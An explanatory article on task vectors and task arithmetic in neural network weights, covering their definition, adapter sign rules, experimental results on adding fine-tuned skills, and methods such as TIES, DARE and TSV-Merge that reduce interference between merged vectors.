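# Task vectors and task arithmetic: adding and subtracting fine-tuned skills in a model's weights

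## What a task vector is and how one is made

Task arithmetic is a method of editing a trained neural network by adding and subtracting sets of weights instead of retraining it. A task vector is a model's weights after it has learned a task minus its weights before. Adding a task vector to a model gives it the skill, and adding several gives it several skills, more or less. Subtracting one makes the model worse at the task or reduces whatever behaviour the training had instilled. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term and the operations, and later work has mostly kept its definitions. Ilharco and colleagues intended subtraction for practical uses such as making a language model less toxic or stopping an image classifier from recognising faces.

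### Weights, pre-training and fine-tuning

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by and adds. T5-Base, a small text model often used in this literature, has 220 million of them. Training sets their values by running examples through the network, measuring how wrong the outputs are with a formula called the loss function, and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. One update of all the weights is called a step, and the learning rate controls its size.

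Developers usually train a network in two stages. In pre-training, it learns from a large, general collection of text or images, which takes most of the computing. Fine-tuning continues from the pre-trained weights on a smaller dataset with one purpose, such as telling traffic signs apart, and usually changes the weights only a little. Ilharco and colleagues define a task as a dataset together with a loss function, so the term includes things most people wouldn't call skills, such as a set of abusive comments paired with the ordinary next-word loss.

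### The definition, with two weights

Write all of a model's weights as one long list, θ. Call the list before fine-tuning θ_pre and the list after it θ_ft. The task vector τ is the difference, entry by entry:

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

To use it, multiply it by a number λ, the scaling coefficient, and add the result to a model's weights:

θ_new = θ + λτ

Suppose a model has only two weights, and fine-tuning moves them from θ_pre = (1.0, 2.0) to θ_ft = (1.4, 1.7). Then τ = (0.4, −0.3), because fine-tuning raised the first weight by 0.4 and lowered the second by 0.3. Applying τ to the pre-trained model with different coefficients gives the following.

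| λ | θ_pre + λτ | What the model is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.4, 1.7) | the fine-tuned model |
| 0.5 | (1.2, 1.85) | halfway between the two |
| 0 | (1.0, 2.0) | the pre-trained model |
| −0.5 | (0.8, 2.15) | past the pre-trained model, on the far side |

Each row differs from the one above it by the same amount, −0.2 in the first weight and +0.15 in the second, so the four models lie on one straight line. Subtraction starts at the fine-tuned model, passes through the base model and continues past it. Points between those two models have a trained model on either side, but no training run has ended in the region beyond the base model. Subtraction assumes that moving the weights in the opposite direction to the one that improves a task will damage that task and little else.

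Ilharco and colleagues build three operations out of this, each of which makes a new vector τ_new that then goes into the same formula, θ_new = θ + λτ_new:

- Negation: τ_new = −τ
- Addition: τ_new = τ_1 + τ_2 + … + τ_n
- Analogy: τ_new = τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A), where A is to B as C is to D, and D is the task one wants

If a second fine-tune of the toy model ends at (0.9, 2.4), its vector is (−0.1, 0.4). Adding the two vectors gives (0.3, 0.1), and with λ = 0.5 the edited model is (1.15, 2.05), the average of the two fine-tuned models. The two vectors change each weight in opposite directions and partly cancel, which is also what goes wrong when people add many vectors. For an example of analogy, let A and B be language modelling on Amazon and Yelp reviews, and let C be judging whether an Amazon review is positive. The formula then gives a vector for judging Yelp reviews without any labelled Yelp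 reviews.

Ilharco and colleagues choose the scaling coefficient λ by testing values on held-out data, typically from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 or 0.1. Each test requires one evaluation and no training. The edited model is the same size as the original and runs at the same speed.

### Precursors, and a second meaning of the name

Moving along the line between two models' weights was an established technique by 2022. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, trace the idea to the 2018 findings that curved paths of low loss connect independently trained networks and that averaging several checkpoints from a single training run gives a solution that generalises better. Interpolation between a pre-trained model and its fine-tuned version followed, and then model soups, in which Wortsman and colleagues averaged several models fine-tuned with different settings.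 Expressed as task vectors, interpolation adds one vector with λ between 0 and 1, and a soup of two models adds two vectors, each with λ = 0.5. Ilharco and colleagues extended this chiefly by moving past the base model, outside the segment between the two models, and by forming combinations, such as the analogy, that no average can express.

The term "task vector" also has a different meaning in research on in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", for example, a model may answer "Yellow". In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) ran such prompts with a dummy query at the end and recorded the hidden state at the last arrow, which is the list of numbers the network computes there at an intermediate layer. They then inserted this state at the same place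 while the model processed a new query without examples. Over 18 simple tasks, the models kept roughly 80–90% of the accuracy they had with the examples, compared with 10–20% with neither examples nor the inserted state. In a footnote, Hendel and colleagues credit the term to Ilharco and colleagues and acknowledge giving it another meaning.

Their task vector is a vector of activations. It has as many entries as a hidden state, so thousands, while a weight difference has millions or billions. It leaves the weights unchanged, so it affects the model only while it is being inserted. Both meanings of "task vector" are in current use. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses the term only for the hidden state. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) cites both kinds in one paragraph, then uses "Task Vectors" in its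 experiments as the name of Hendel's method. The formulas above apply only to weight differences.

### A recipe

Most later experiments copy the recipe Ilharco and colleagues used for CLIP, an image classifier that matches pictures to written labels. They fine-tuned a separate copy of CLIP on each of eight datasets: car models, textures, two sets of satellite images, traffic signs, handwritten digits, house numbers and scenes. Each copy trained for 2,000 steps, with 128 images per step, using AdamW, a standard variant of gradient descent. The learning rate rose to 0.00001 over the first 200 steps and then declined along a cosine curve. They then subtracted the original weights from each copy's weights to get eight task vectors.

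A classifier normally ends in a layer with one output per category, so a task with new categories would need a new layer, whose weights would have no counterpart in the base model to subtract. CLIP avoids this problem because its text encoder generates the last layer from the category names. Ilharco and colleagues froze that layer during fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned model had no learnable weights that the base model lacked. Their text models don't have this problem because they output their answers as words.

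### Why the vectors must share an architecture and a starting point

Subtraction pairs each weight in one model with the weight in the same position in the other, so the two models must have the same architecture. If the architectures differ, the weights differ in number or layout and don't match up one to one.

The second requirement is that the models be fine-tuned from a common base model. Two networks of identical shape, trained from different random starting weights, may be equally good at the same task even though their individual weights don't correspond. This can happen because the units inside a layer have no natural order, so swapping two of them, along with the weights that lead in and out, doesn't change what the network computes. Song and Zheng put the number of equivalent arrangements at (n!)^L for a network with L hidden layers of n units each, which is 3,628,800 for a single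 layer of ten units. Adding a weight difference from one network to another whose units are in a different order changes the wrong units. Fine-tuning from a common base model prevents this because the units keep their positions from pre-training.

The distance between models also matters. Models that start from the same base and move only a little tend to stay in one "basin", a region of weight space where the loss is low throughout. The loss then doesn't rise along the straight line between them, a property called linear mode connectivity. Song and Zheng show that averaging two models' weights gives a loss at most (L/8)·‖θ_1 − θ_2‖² above the average of their losses, where L measures how sharply the loss surface can curve. Halving the distance between the models reduces this bound to a quarter of its value.

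Ilharco and colleagues did arithmetic only on models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights. They noted that this restriction is not very limiting in practice, because people tend to fine-tune a few popular base models. When they wrote the paper, they counted over 3,000 models on the Hugging Face Hub, a public repository, that were fine-tuned from the same version of BERT, an older text model.

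### What makes a vector good or bad

Ilharco and colleagues tested the effect of learning rate by fine-tuning CLIP on handwritten digits and on satellite images at various rates, then adding the two task vectors. Higher rates hurt the fine-tuned models somewhat and the combined model more, so a rate that looks acceptable for a single model may still produce a vector that combines poorly with others. They suspected that this explains some of the variation in their results with language models, which they had downloaded from people who had chosen their own learning rates.

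*How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* (2025) reports the opposite tendency. In its language-modelling runs, a larger learning rate and stronger weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) made merging more effective, even among models whose individual losses were about equal. The two findings may not conflict. In that paper's test on small images, the merged models were two continuations of one run, trained on the same data with different random seeds and a lowered learning rate for the final stretch. Averaging two solutions to the same task is less disruptive than adding vectors from different tasks. For vectors from different tasks, the advice to keep the learning rate low still looks right, though the only direct evidence is from one pair of easy image tasks.

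Researchers have studied training length more. Ilharco and colleagues compared task vectors taken partway through fine-tuning with the final one and found that the direction settles early. Adding a vector taken after a few hundred steps gave about the same accuracy as adding the final one.

There is a simple reason to expect something like this. Suppose fine-tuning consisted of one step of plain gradient descent over the whole dataset. The step subtracts the gradient of the loss, ∇ℒ, times the learning rate η, so the task vector would be

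τ = −η∇ℒ(θ_pre)

and adding the vectors of several tasks would be the same thing as taking one step on all their losses together. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) sets up the comparison for any number of passes over the data. *Model Merging* (2026) gives the outcome: the match is exact after one pass, and approximate after more, with an error of order η². In its vision experiments the first pass dominated the task vector in both size and direction, and models trained for a single pass merged as well as fully trained ones. Real fine-tuning uses small batches and AdamW, so the exact statement is an idealisation.

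The same expansion shows that scaling a task vector by λ differs from scaling the learning rate by λ during training. Take two steps whose gradients at the starting point are g_1 and g_2. The first step moves the weights, which changes the second step's gradient by about −ηH_2g_1, where H_2 describes how that gradient varies with the weights. So τ ≈ −η(g_1 + g_2) + η²H_2g_1. Halving τ halves both terms, whereas training with half the learning rate halves the first term and quarters the second. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) makes the general point that scaling a task vector preserves the relative size of the interactions between steps, while training with a lower learning rate reduces it.

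Fine-tuning for 2,000 steps instead of a few hundred makes the combined model worse, according to *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (Horoi, Wolf and colleagues, 2025). They repeated the eight-task CLIP experiment with fine-tuning runs of 2 to 2,048 steps. The average accuracy of the single models rose from 88.4% at 256 steps to 90.0% at 2,048, but the model made by adding their vectors was about three points better at 256 steps than at 2,048. By their measurements, the standard recipe of 2,000 steps is about eight times too long for addition on its own benchmark. With T5-Base on seven language tasks, the single models gained 3.7 points between 256 and 2,048 steps, while the combined model lost 3.7. Horoi and colleagues attribute the loss to a small number of hard examples that the models memorise late in training, because merging erases what was memorised.

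Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, complicate this by finding that the best training length depends on the merging method. They fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 language models of 0.8 to 4 billion weights in five domains, and measured training length as a multiple of the point where each model did best on held-out data. Plain averaging worked best with models stopped before that point, and methods that prune the vectors before combining them worked best with models trained well past it. Task arithmetic fell in between. On mathematics it did best with models stopped at a quarter of the optimum, while in other domains some overtraining did little harm. They also report that merged models refuse harmful requests more often when the fine-tuned models were trained longer, but for the 4-billion model under task arithmetic the refusal rate was 49% at a quarter of the optimum,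 42% at the optimum and 50% at three times the optimum, which shows no clear trend. Both studies concern merging, which adds vectors, so a good stopping point for a vector meant to be subtracted could well be different.

The random seed, which determines things like the order of the training examples, seems to matter little, though the evidence is thin. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned five CLIP models on the digits and five on the satellite images, changing only the seed within each group. They then added the vectors for all 25 pairings of a digit model with a satellite model, and accuracy barely differed between pairings. They cautioned that language tasks might show more variation.

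### Adapters, and a trap with signs

Few people now fine-tune every weight of a large language model. The common alternative is LoRA, which freezes each pre-trained weight matrix W and learns a change to it as a product, ΔW = BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W is 1,000 by 1,000 and B has 8 columns, B and A together hold 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Horoi and colleagues point out that the product, times a fixed scaling constant, is exactly the difference between the fine-tuned and pre-trained weights. A LoRA adapter is therefore a task vector stored in factored form.

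Subtracting an adapter whose weight change is stored as two factors, B and A, means negating only one of them. Negating both leaves the change as it was, because (−B)(−A) = BA. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) give this rule in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*. They trained an adapter for GPT-2 Large, an older language model, on toxic comments. With the adapter attached, 34.3% of the sentences they sampled were toxic. The figure was the same with both factors negated, but fell to 0.1% with only B negated. The model with no adapter produced 5.8%. Scaling should also be applied to only one factor, since halving both leaves a quarter of the change.

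Other adapters need different rules. (IA)³, which Zhang and colleagues also tested, multiplies some of the network's internal signals by learned factors l that start at 1. The learned change is therefore l − 1, and reversing it gives a factor of 2 − l, so 1.3 becomes 0.7. Using −l instead flips the sign of those signals. When Zhang and colleagues tried this at full strength, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) rose from about 17 to 844.

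Adding the factors of two LoRA adapters separately gives the product (B_1 + B_2)(A_1 + A_2), which contains the two wanted changes, B_1A_1 and B_2A_2, but also B_1A_2 and B_2A_1, which neither fine-tune produced. Zhang and colleagues combined adapters this way and still got gains, mostly with adapters that shared the same random initial A. Different initial values made the results only slightly worse. Horoi and colleagues advise against this method because the factors of two adapters may not match. Multiplying out each BA before adding or subtracting avoids the extra terms. It also avoids the mistake of negating both B and A when subtracting, which leaves their product unchanged.

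## Adding task vectors to combine skills

Combining skills involves adding up their task vectors and finding the scaling coefficient λ at which the sum works best. Ilharco and colleagues tried 21 values of λ, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and compared the edited models on held-out labelled examples that weren't used in fine-tuning. They kept the value that did best and scored that model on every task.

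A single λ multiplies the whole sum, so every task gets the same weight. Separate coefficients could do better, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. With 21 values to try for each coefficient, two tasks give 441 combinations and eight give about 38 billion. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look at Model Merging*, note that most later methods share one coefficient for this reason. When they tuned the coefficients separately, using methods that don't try every combination, accuracy rose further.

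The best λ varied a lot between the original experiments, though values from 0.3 to 0.5 came close to the best in many of them. A value below 1 makes sense because Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors from different tasks are nearly at right angles. The sum of eight such vectors of equal length is √8, or about 2.8, times as long as any one of them. At λ = 1, the edited model is therefore much further from the base model than any of the fine-tuned models, while at λ = 0.35 it is about as far away as they are. This is only a rough guide (it would suggest 0.7 for two vectors), so λ is still worth tuning.

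Plain averaging of n models sets λ to 1/n, which is 0.5 for two models and 0.125 for eight. With eight models, a λ between 0.3 and 0.5 applies each task vector 2.4 to 4 times as strongly as averaging would.

### Eight image tasks

The first experiments, from 2022, used the eight CLIP vectors described earlier. Some of the tasks are much harder than others, so Ilharco and colleagues report normalized accuracy, which is the edited model's accuracy divided by that of the model fine-tuned on that task alone. If the fine-tuned model gets 95% of traffic signs right and the edited model gets 90%, the normalized accuracy is 94.7%. Using a separate fine-tuned model for each of the eight tasks scores 100% by definition.

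Adding the vectors two at a time gave models that averaged 98.9% on their two tasks. Ilharco and colleagues also paired each of the eight vectors with one for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories. The ImageNet vector took around 40,000 training steps, compared with 2,000 for the others. Most of these pairs were also competitive with the two specialist models, so adding vectors can work well even when one of the datasets is large.

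They then tried every subset of the eight vectors. Accuracy averaged over all eight tasks, including those whose vectors they had left out, rose as they added more vectors. But accuracy averaged over only the tasks in the sum fell, because the vectors interfere with one another. The best model reached 91.2% with all eight vectors available.

The 91.2% average could hide a poor result on one task, since seven tasks at 100% and one below 30% would give the same figure. CLIP can also do these tasks to some extent without fine-tuning. Based on the accuracies that Ilharco and colleagues list for the largest of their three CLIP models, that model would score about 69% on the same scale before fine-tuning. If the 91.2% came from that model, adding the task vectors kept roughly 70% of the improvement from the eight fine-tunes.

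Adding every available vector is often not the best choice. Ilharco and colleagues suggest trying different subsets, or using a greedy search that goes through the vectors one at a time and keeps those that improve held-out accuracy.

### Text models from a public repository

For text, Ilharco and colleagues used six T5-Base models that other people had fine-tuned and uploaded to the Hugging Face Hub. The tasks were judging film reviews, two kinds of question answering, summarising news, writing questions about a passage, and writing sentences under constraints. Adding two task vectors to the base model kept, on average, 96.7% of the fine-tuned models' performance. Results varied more than with images, and in several cases the combined model beat the fine-tuned ones. They found this somewhat surprising, because the tasks differ in the length and type of text, and the base model starts much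 further behind the fine-tuned ones. This test was also more realistic than the CLIP one, since they had no control over how the models were trained.

Adding larger numbers of text vectors works less well. *Fine-Grained Model Merging via Modular Expert Recombination* (2026) compares merging methods on seven tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of short English comprehension exercises. The separately fine-tuned models average 82.0 and the base model 44.5. Task arithmetic reaches 69.7, while averaging the seven models reaches only 56.1, so the choice of λ matters a good deal. On the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, task arithmetic scores 47.3, below the base model's 52.7, a loss that the overall average doesn't show.

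Ilharco and colleagues also used addition to improve a model on a single task. They fine-tuned T5-Base on each of four GLUE tasks and found 427 compatible checkpoints (saved sets of weights) on the Hub. They tried adding each checkpoint's task vector to each of the four fine-tuned models, and used held-out data to choose the best checkpoint and λ.

| GLUE task | Fine-tuned | With the chosen vector added |
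|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 88.5 | 89.3 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 77.3 | 77.5 |
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 94.5 | 94.7 |
| Average | 78.1 | 78.6 |

The average gain is 0.5 points, but it comes from the best of 427 candidates. If none of the vectors helped, and each moved the held-out score up or down at random with a standard deviation of one point, the best would still appear to improve the model by about three points. A gain measured on the data used to choose the vector is therefore almost worthless as evidence. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a comparison of merging methods, treats any score selected from a sweep on the test items as an upper bound on what fresh items would give.

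Ilharco and colleagues avoided the worst of this problem. They chose the vector using a held-out part of each training set, so the selection doesn't inflate the scores in the table, and they averaged over three random seeds. The result is still weak. The gains on two of the four tasks are only 0.2 points, and the table includes no measure of spread. If the search included λ = 0, as in their other addition experiments, it could also fall back on the original model when no vector helped, which makes losses unlikely. The 0.5-point gain comes only from the selected vectors, so it doesn't show what a typical public vector would do, and most of the 427 could be harmful without changing the table.

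### What addition saves over joint training, and what it costs

Instead of adding eight task vectors, one can fine-tune a single model on all eight datasets together. When Ilharco and colleagues did this with the same training settings, the model reached 99.4% of the accuracy of eight specialist models, compared with 91.2% for the best result from addition. Joint training is therefore the better choice for someone who has all the data and can do the training run, at least on these tasks.

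Adding task vectors is useful when joint training on all the tasks is impractical. It doesn't require the training datasets to be in one place, so it works even if the people who made the vectors have kept their data private or deleted it. Extending a model from eight skills to nine takes one new fine-tune and a new search for the scaling coefficient λ, whereas joint training would have to start again with all nine datasets. Addition can also use models that other people have already trained.

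The usual way to combine models without retraining is an ensemble, which runs each model on the input and averages their outputs, so two models take twice the computation. Ilharco and colleagues compared ensembles of two CLIP models with single models made by adding the two models' task vectors. The accuracies of the two methods had a correlation of 0.99. The ensembles were slightly more accurate on average, but addition gets most of their benefit with the computation of one model.

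However, the method needs labelled examples from every task to search for λ. Yang and colleagues set aside 10% of the training data for nine image tasks and four language tasks. They compared using this data to find the best coefficients for the task vectors with using it to train the weights of an already merged model by ordinary gradient descent. Training worked better for every merging method they tried, and on image tasks it still worked better with one labelled example per category.

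Yang and colleagues give a geometric explanation. Whatever the coefficients, the edited model can differ from the base model only by a combination of the nine task vectors, and these combinations cover a very small part of the space of possible weights. For one CLIP model merged by task arithmetic, gradient descent improved accuracy by 17.7 points. The improvement vanished when they kept only the part of the weight change that a combination of task vectors could have produced.

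On the image tasks, fine-tuning the base model on the held-out examples, without task vectors, also beat task arithmetic with its best coefficients. Fine-tuning a merged model instead worked better still, so the vectors did provide a useful starting point. The success of fine-tuning is a serious objection to the standard procedure, because anyone with labels for the λ search already has the data needed to train. However, the search needs far less memory than training, and it could run without pooling even the held-out data, since each owner could score the 21 candidate models privately and share only the scores.

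### Current language models

CLIP and T5-Base are small, old models, but merging has since become common among people who build on open language models. Song and Zheng report that merged models have reached the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and that toolkits such as MergeKit let people merge models without knowing the algorithms well. Task arithmetic is now mostly a baseline for newer methods. *ResMerge* (2026), which proposes one such method, describes task arithmetic as simple, often effective and commonly used as a baseline.

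Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) ran the largest test on recent models in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*. They collected 12 public checkpoints for each of four base models, two Llama 3 and two Qwen3, with 3 to 8 billion weights. Different people had fine-tuned the checkpoints for different purposes. They merged random subsets of each model's 12 checkpoints and measured average accuracy on 16 standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The results below are for task arithmetic, averaged over the four base models.

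| Checkpoints merged | Share of results better than the base model | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | −1.11 |
| 2 | 49% | −0.02 |
| 4 | 88% | +0.50 |
| 6 | 100% | +0.74 |
| 12 | 100% | +1.02 |

Three quarters of the fine-tuned checkpoints were worse than their own base model on these general benchmarks, yet adding six or more of them gave a better model every time. (With 12 there is only one possible merge per base model, so the last row covers four merges.) Hitit and colleagues tested five other merging methods, most of them designed to reduce interference, and concluded that only task arithmetic gave reliable gains. But a gain of one point is small, and these experiments tested something different from the 2022 ones. The 16 benchmarks measure general ability, not whether the merged model kept the skills that the 12 checkpoints were trained for.

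The study is harder to use as a guide because its formula adds the vectors with λ = 1, while its discussion describes the method as effectively averaging them. With 12 vectors, the sum is 12 times the average and would be far outside the range that worked for CLIP. Hitit and colleagues also report that merges usually beat the best single checkpoint, but their table lists 75% of the individual Qwen3 4B checkpoints as better than the "best" one, which can't be right. Their comparison with the base model is safer to rely on.

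### Addition in released models

Developers combine fine-tuned models this way, though they may not call it task arithmetic. *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026), a technical report on small language models for finance and the Thai language, defines its merge as a weighted average of checkpoints and rewrites it as the base model plus a weighted sum of fine-tuning differences. These weights must add up to 1, a restriction that task arithmetic doesn't have. For example, the weights for eight task vectors at λ = 0.4 add up to 3.2.

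*Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model of the same name, describes merging expert models that separate teams had trained for areas such as code, safety and long documents. All the experts started from a common instruction-following model. Cohere merged them twice, first after training on example answers and again after training on preferences between answers. Both times it used a weighted average, with weights it adjusted by hand and by brute-force search. The released model therefore contains a sum of fine-tuning differences whose weights total 1. Cohere also tried task vectors without that limit, but found no significant improvement to justify the extra complexity.

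The company merged expert models largely for organisational reasons. Each team could choose its own data and training settings without waiting for the others, and the company could rebalance the final model with little compute by changing how much weight each expert received. Giving an expert more weight usually improved the model in that expert's area, but the damage to other areas was much harder to predict.

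Cohere also kept changing how it trained the experts, whereas academic researchers usually take the fine-tuned models as given and look for the best way to merge them. To find experts that damaged the others, Cohere made merges with one expert left out. Small differences in style or formatting between the experts' data were enough to cause problems, which Cohere addressed by including a little data from other areas in each expert's training. The strongest reasoning models sometimes produced worse merges than weaker ones did. Merging took little time, but testing each candidate was the bottleneck because the company tracked about 500 evaluation metrics. A search over 21 values of λ is quick on eight image datasets but much slower with that many metrics.

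Before releasing the merged model, Cohere trained it further on high-quality answers and human preferences, partly to repair flaws that merging had introduced.

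## Interference between added vectors and methods that reduce it

Interference is the accuracy that a task loses when other tasks' vectors are added to the model along with its own, and it grows with the number of vectors. In *Task Vector Bases*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) added 8, 14 and 20 image-task vectors to the CLIP model ViT-B/32. The plain sum averaged 70.8%, 65.3% and 60.5% accuracy on the three sets of tasks, compared with 48.1%, 56.9% and 55.6% for the base model. With 20 tasks, adding the vectors therefore improved average accuracy by less than five points.

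### How two vectors conflict

Suppose a single unit of the network has three weights, and two fine-tunes change them as follows.

| Weight | τ_1 | τ_2 | τ_1 + τ_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Second | +0.1 | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Third | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.4 |

The two changes to the first weight have opposite signs and nearly cancel, leaving task 1 with a fifth of its change and task 2 with a small change in the wrong direction. On the second weight, the large entry of τ_2 outweighs the small one of τ_1. The sum is −0.8, which is close to task 2's change but opposite in sign to task 1's change of +0.1. Only the third weight moves in the right direction for both tasks. The scaling coefficient λ can't fix this because it multiplies all three sums by the same number.

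How much a conflict hurts also depends on the inputs. A weight multiplies its input, so if task 1's inputs to the second weight are always zero, the −0.8 does task 1 no harm. *Whoever Started the Interference Should End It* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines interference as the average squared difference between a layer's output with the merged weights and its output with a task's fine-tuned weights, using that task's own inputs to the layer. In the paper's measurements, the error built up from layer to layer, and for task arithmetic it reached nearly 50% of the output at the end of the network.

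### What the angle between two vectors can explain

Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors match. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (a right angle) to −1 (opposite directions). For the two vectors in the table, it is about −0.44.

Most pairs of the CLIP vectors are nearly at right angles, with cosines close to zero. Ilharco and colleagues found the highest cosines among the vectors for handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, which all involve reading digits, and between the vectors for the two satellite datasets. They speculated that the near-right angles allow vectors to be added with little interference.

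Near-zero cosines are weak evidence that task vectors add well because they are at right angles, since almost any two vectors of this size are nearly at right angles. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.0001 for 100 million weights. A value near zero would therefore appear if the tasks were unrelated, but also if the vectors were pure noise. Related tasks have higher cosines than chance can produce, but these fit the explanation badly, because it would mean that related tasks combine worst. Ilharco and colleagues mention that applying the digits vector alone improves accuracy on house numbers.

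A cosine of zero doesn't rule out conflict either. The vectors (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) are at right angles, and their sum is (1, 0), so the first weight moves twice as far as it would for either task alone and the second doesn't move. Hitit and colleagues found the same mixture of agreement and conflict in language models. The cosines between their public checkpoints were close to zero overall, but a given pair pointed in similar directions in some layers and in opposing directions in others.

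Zeng and colleagues prove a bound that makes the point in another way. For coefficients that are non-negative and add up to 1, the merged model's loss on task i exceeds that of the fine-tuned model by at most

L_i · C · (1 + ε)

where L_i limits how sharply the loss can curve, C limits the squared length of the vectors, and ε is the largest similarity between any two of them. With perfect right angles ε is zero and the bound becomes L_i · C. They give the same bound for the base model with no vectors added. So orthogonality by itself guarantees only that addition has no worse a worst case than doing nothing. Addition often does far better than that, and something else has to account for it, such as each vector affecting only its own task's inputs (weight disentanglement).

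### Removing entries: TIES and DARE

TIES, which Yadav and colleagues proposed in 2023, works on individual weights in three steps. Take the two vectors from the table.

1. Trim. Keep only the largest entries of each vector, ignoring sign, and set the rest to zero. Keeping two of three gives (0.5, 0, 0.3) and (−0.4, −0.9, 0).
2. Elect a sign for each weight. On the first weight the positive entry is larger, 0.5 against 0.4, so the positive sign wins and the −0.4 becomes zero.
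3. Merge what survives. Each weight here has one surviving entry, which gives (0.5, −0.9, 0.3), and λ then scales the result.

Task 1 now has its full change on the first weight, and task 2 has none of its own there. The second weight is no better than before, since task 1 still gets a large, unwanted negative change. TIES stops entries from cancelling, but it doesn't protect a task from another task's large entries. Model Breadcrumbs, a later method, addresses those more directly by filtering out a vector's extreme entries as well as its negligible ones, according to *Merge and Conquer* (2026).

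DARE (Yu and colleagues, 2024) sets each entry of a task vector to zero with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p to compensate. At p = 0.9, about a tenth of the entries remain, each ten times its original size. Two vectors then both keep an entry for the same weight only 1% of the time, so direct collisions are rare. *Souper-Model* (2025) lists the assumption behind this, that most of a task vector's entries can be removed without meaningful loss.

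One reason to expect little from DARE alone is that its rescaling makes each entry correct on average, so the merged weights, averaged over many random draws, equal the plain sum. A single draw is that sum plus noise. Any systematic gain must come from how the network responds to the noise, or from a second step such as TIES, which people often apply afterwards.

### Working on whole layers: TSV-Merge

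A task's change to a layer's weights is a matrix. TSV-Merge (Gargiulo and colleagues, 2025) uses the singular value decomposition, which writes this matrix as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ. It adds u to the output in proportion to σ and to the input's component along v. Crisostomi's thesis *Model Merging* argues that a few strong pieces account for most of a task vector because it inherits this low-rank structure from gradients.

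Hitit and colleagues set out the procedure, which runs separately in every layer:

1. Decompose each task's change into its pieces.
2. With T tasks, keep the strongest 1/T of each task's pieces. For eight tasks and a layer with 800 pieces per task, that is 100 each, or 800 in all.
3. Put the input directions of all the tasks side by side, and do the same with the output directions.
4. Replace each collection with the closest one in which all directions are at right angles.
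5. Rebuild a single matrix from the new directions and the old strengths, multiply it by λ and add it to the base model.

Step 4 reduces interference. Suppose a piece from task 1 and a piece from task 2 have input directions with a cosine similarity of 0.6. An input along the first direction then also triggers task 2's change, at 60% of full strength. Making the directions perpendicular prevents this, but it also moves both of them a little from where fine-tuning put them.

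### Using the span of a layer's inputs

Minimising interference directly, as Cheng and colleagues measure it, requires each task's inputs, which someone merging downloaded models may not have. Cheng and colleagues therefore recover the inputs approximately from the task vector.

In a linear layer, the gradient for one unit's weights is the input multiplied by a number. Every training step therefore changes those weights by a weighted sum of the inputs in the batch. If a given example produces much the same input to the layer throughout fine-tuning, the total change is also a weighted sum of the task's inputs. The rows of the task vector, one for each unit, can then stand in for the data. With τ_m for the merged vector in a layer, the method minimises

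Σ_i ‖(τ_m − τ_i) τ_iᵀ‖² / ‖τ_i‖²

The product inside measures how differently the merged and original changes respond to task i's stand-in inputs. Dividing by the squared length stops tasks with large vectors from dominating. The search starts at the plain sum and takes 300 steps of gradient descent in each layer. The method needs no data and no λ, and took under two minutes on ViT-B/32.

For the single unit in the table, the response of τ_1 to itself is 0.35 (the sum of its squared entries), and the response of τ_2 to itself is 0.98. The plain sum's responses to τ_1 and τ_2 are only 0.09 and 0.72. One vector that restores both original values is roughly (0.46, −1.20, 0.81). Picking or averaging entries could not produce this vector, because its third entry is larger than the third entries of τ_1 and τ_2 combined.

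By this formula, interference depends on every pairing of a row in one vector with a row in the other, and the contributions cannot cancel. The overall cosine is a poor guide to it because the cosine compares each unit's row only with the same unit's row in the other vector and adds up the results, so positive and negative matches can cancel.

The assumption of stable inputs is less well supported than the results. Cheng and colleagues call the inputs highly consistent because, in most layers, one minus the cosine between the inputs before and after fine-tuning stays below 0.4. But a value of 0.4 corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees, so inputs below that threshold can still change direction substantially. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which the merged model did poorly after they replaced the task vector's rows in the objective with random vectors.

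### Gains over the plain sum

The table gives each method's gain in points over task arithmetic. The figures come from Cheng and colleagues, except the one for TSV-Merge, which compares two results from Zeng and colleagues. The image column uses ordinary accuracy, and the others use scores relative to the separate fine-tuned models.

| Method | ViT-B/32, eight image tasks | RoBERTa-Base, eight GLUE tasks | RoBERTa-Large, same tasks | Llama 2 13B, three models |
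|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIES | +3.3 | −3.1 | +1.5 | +2.2 |
| DARE | not tested | −4.1 | 0.0 | +3.6 |
| DARE, then TIES | not tested | −2.2 | +1.9 | +6.8 |
| TSV-Merge | +14.9 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Layer inputs | +16.1 | +17.5 | +17.9 | +11.1 |

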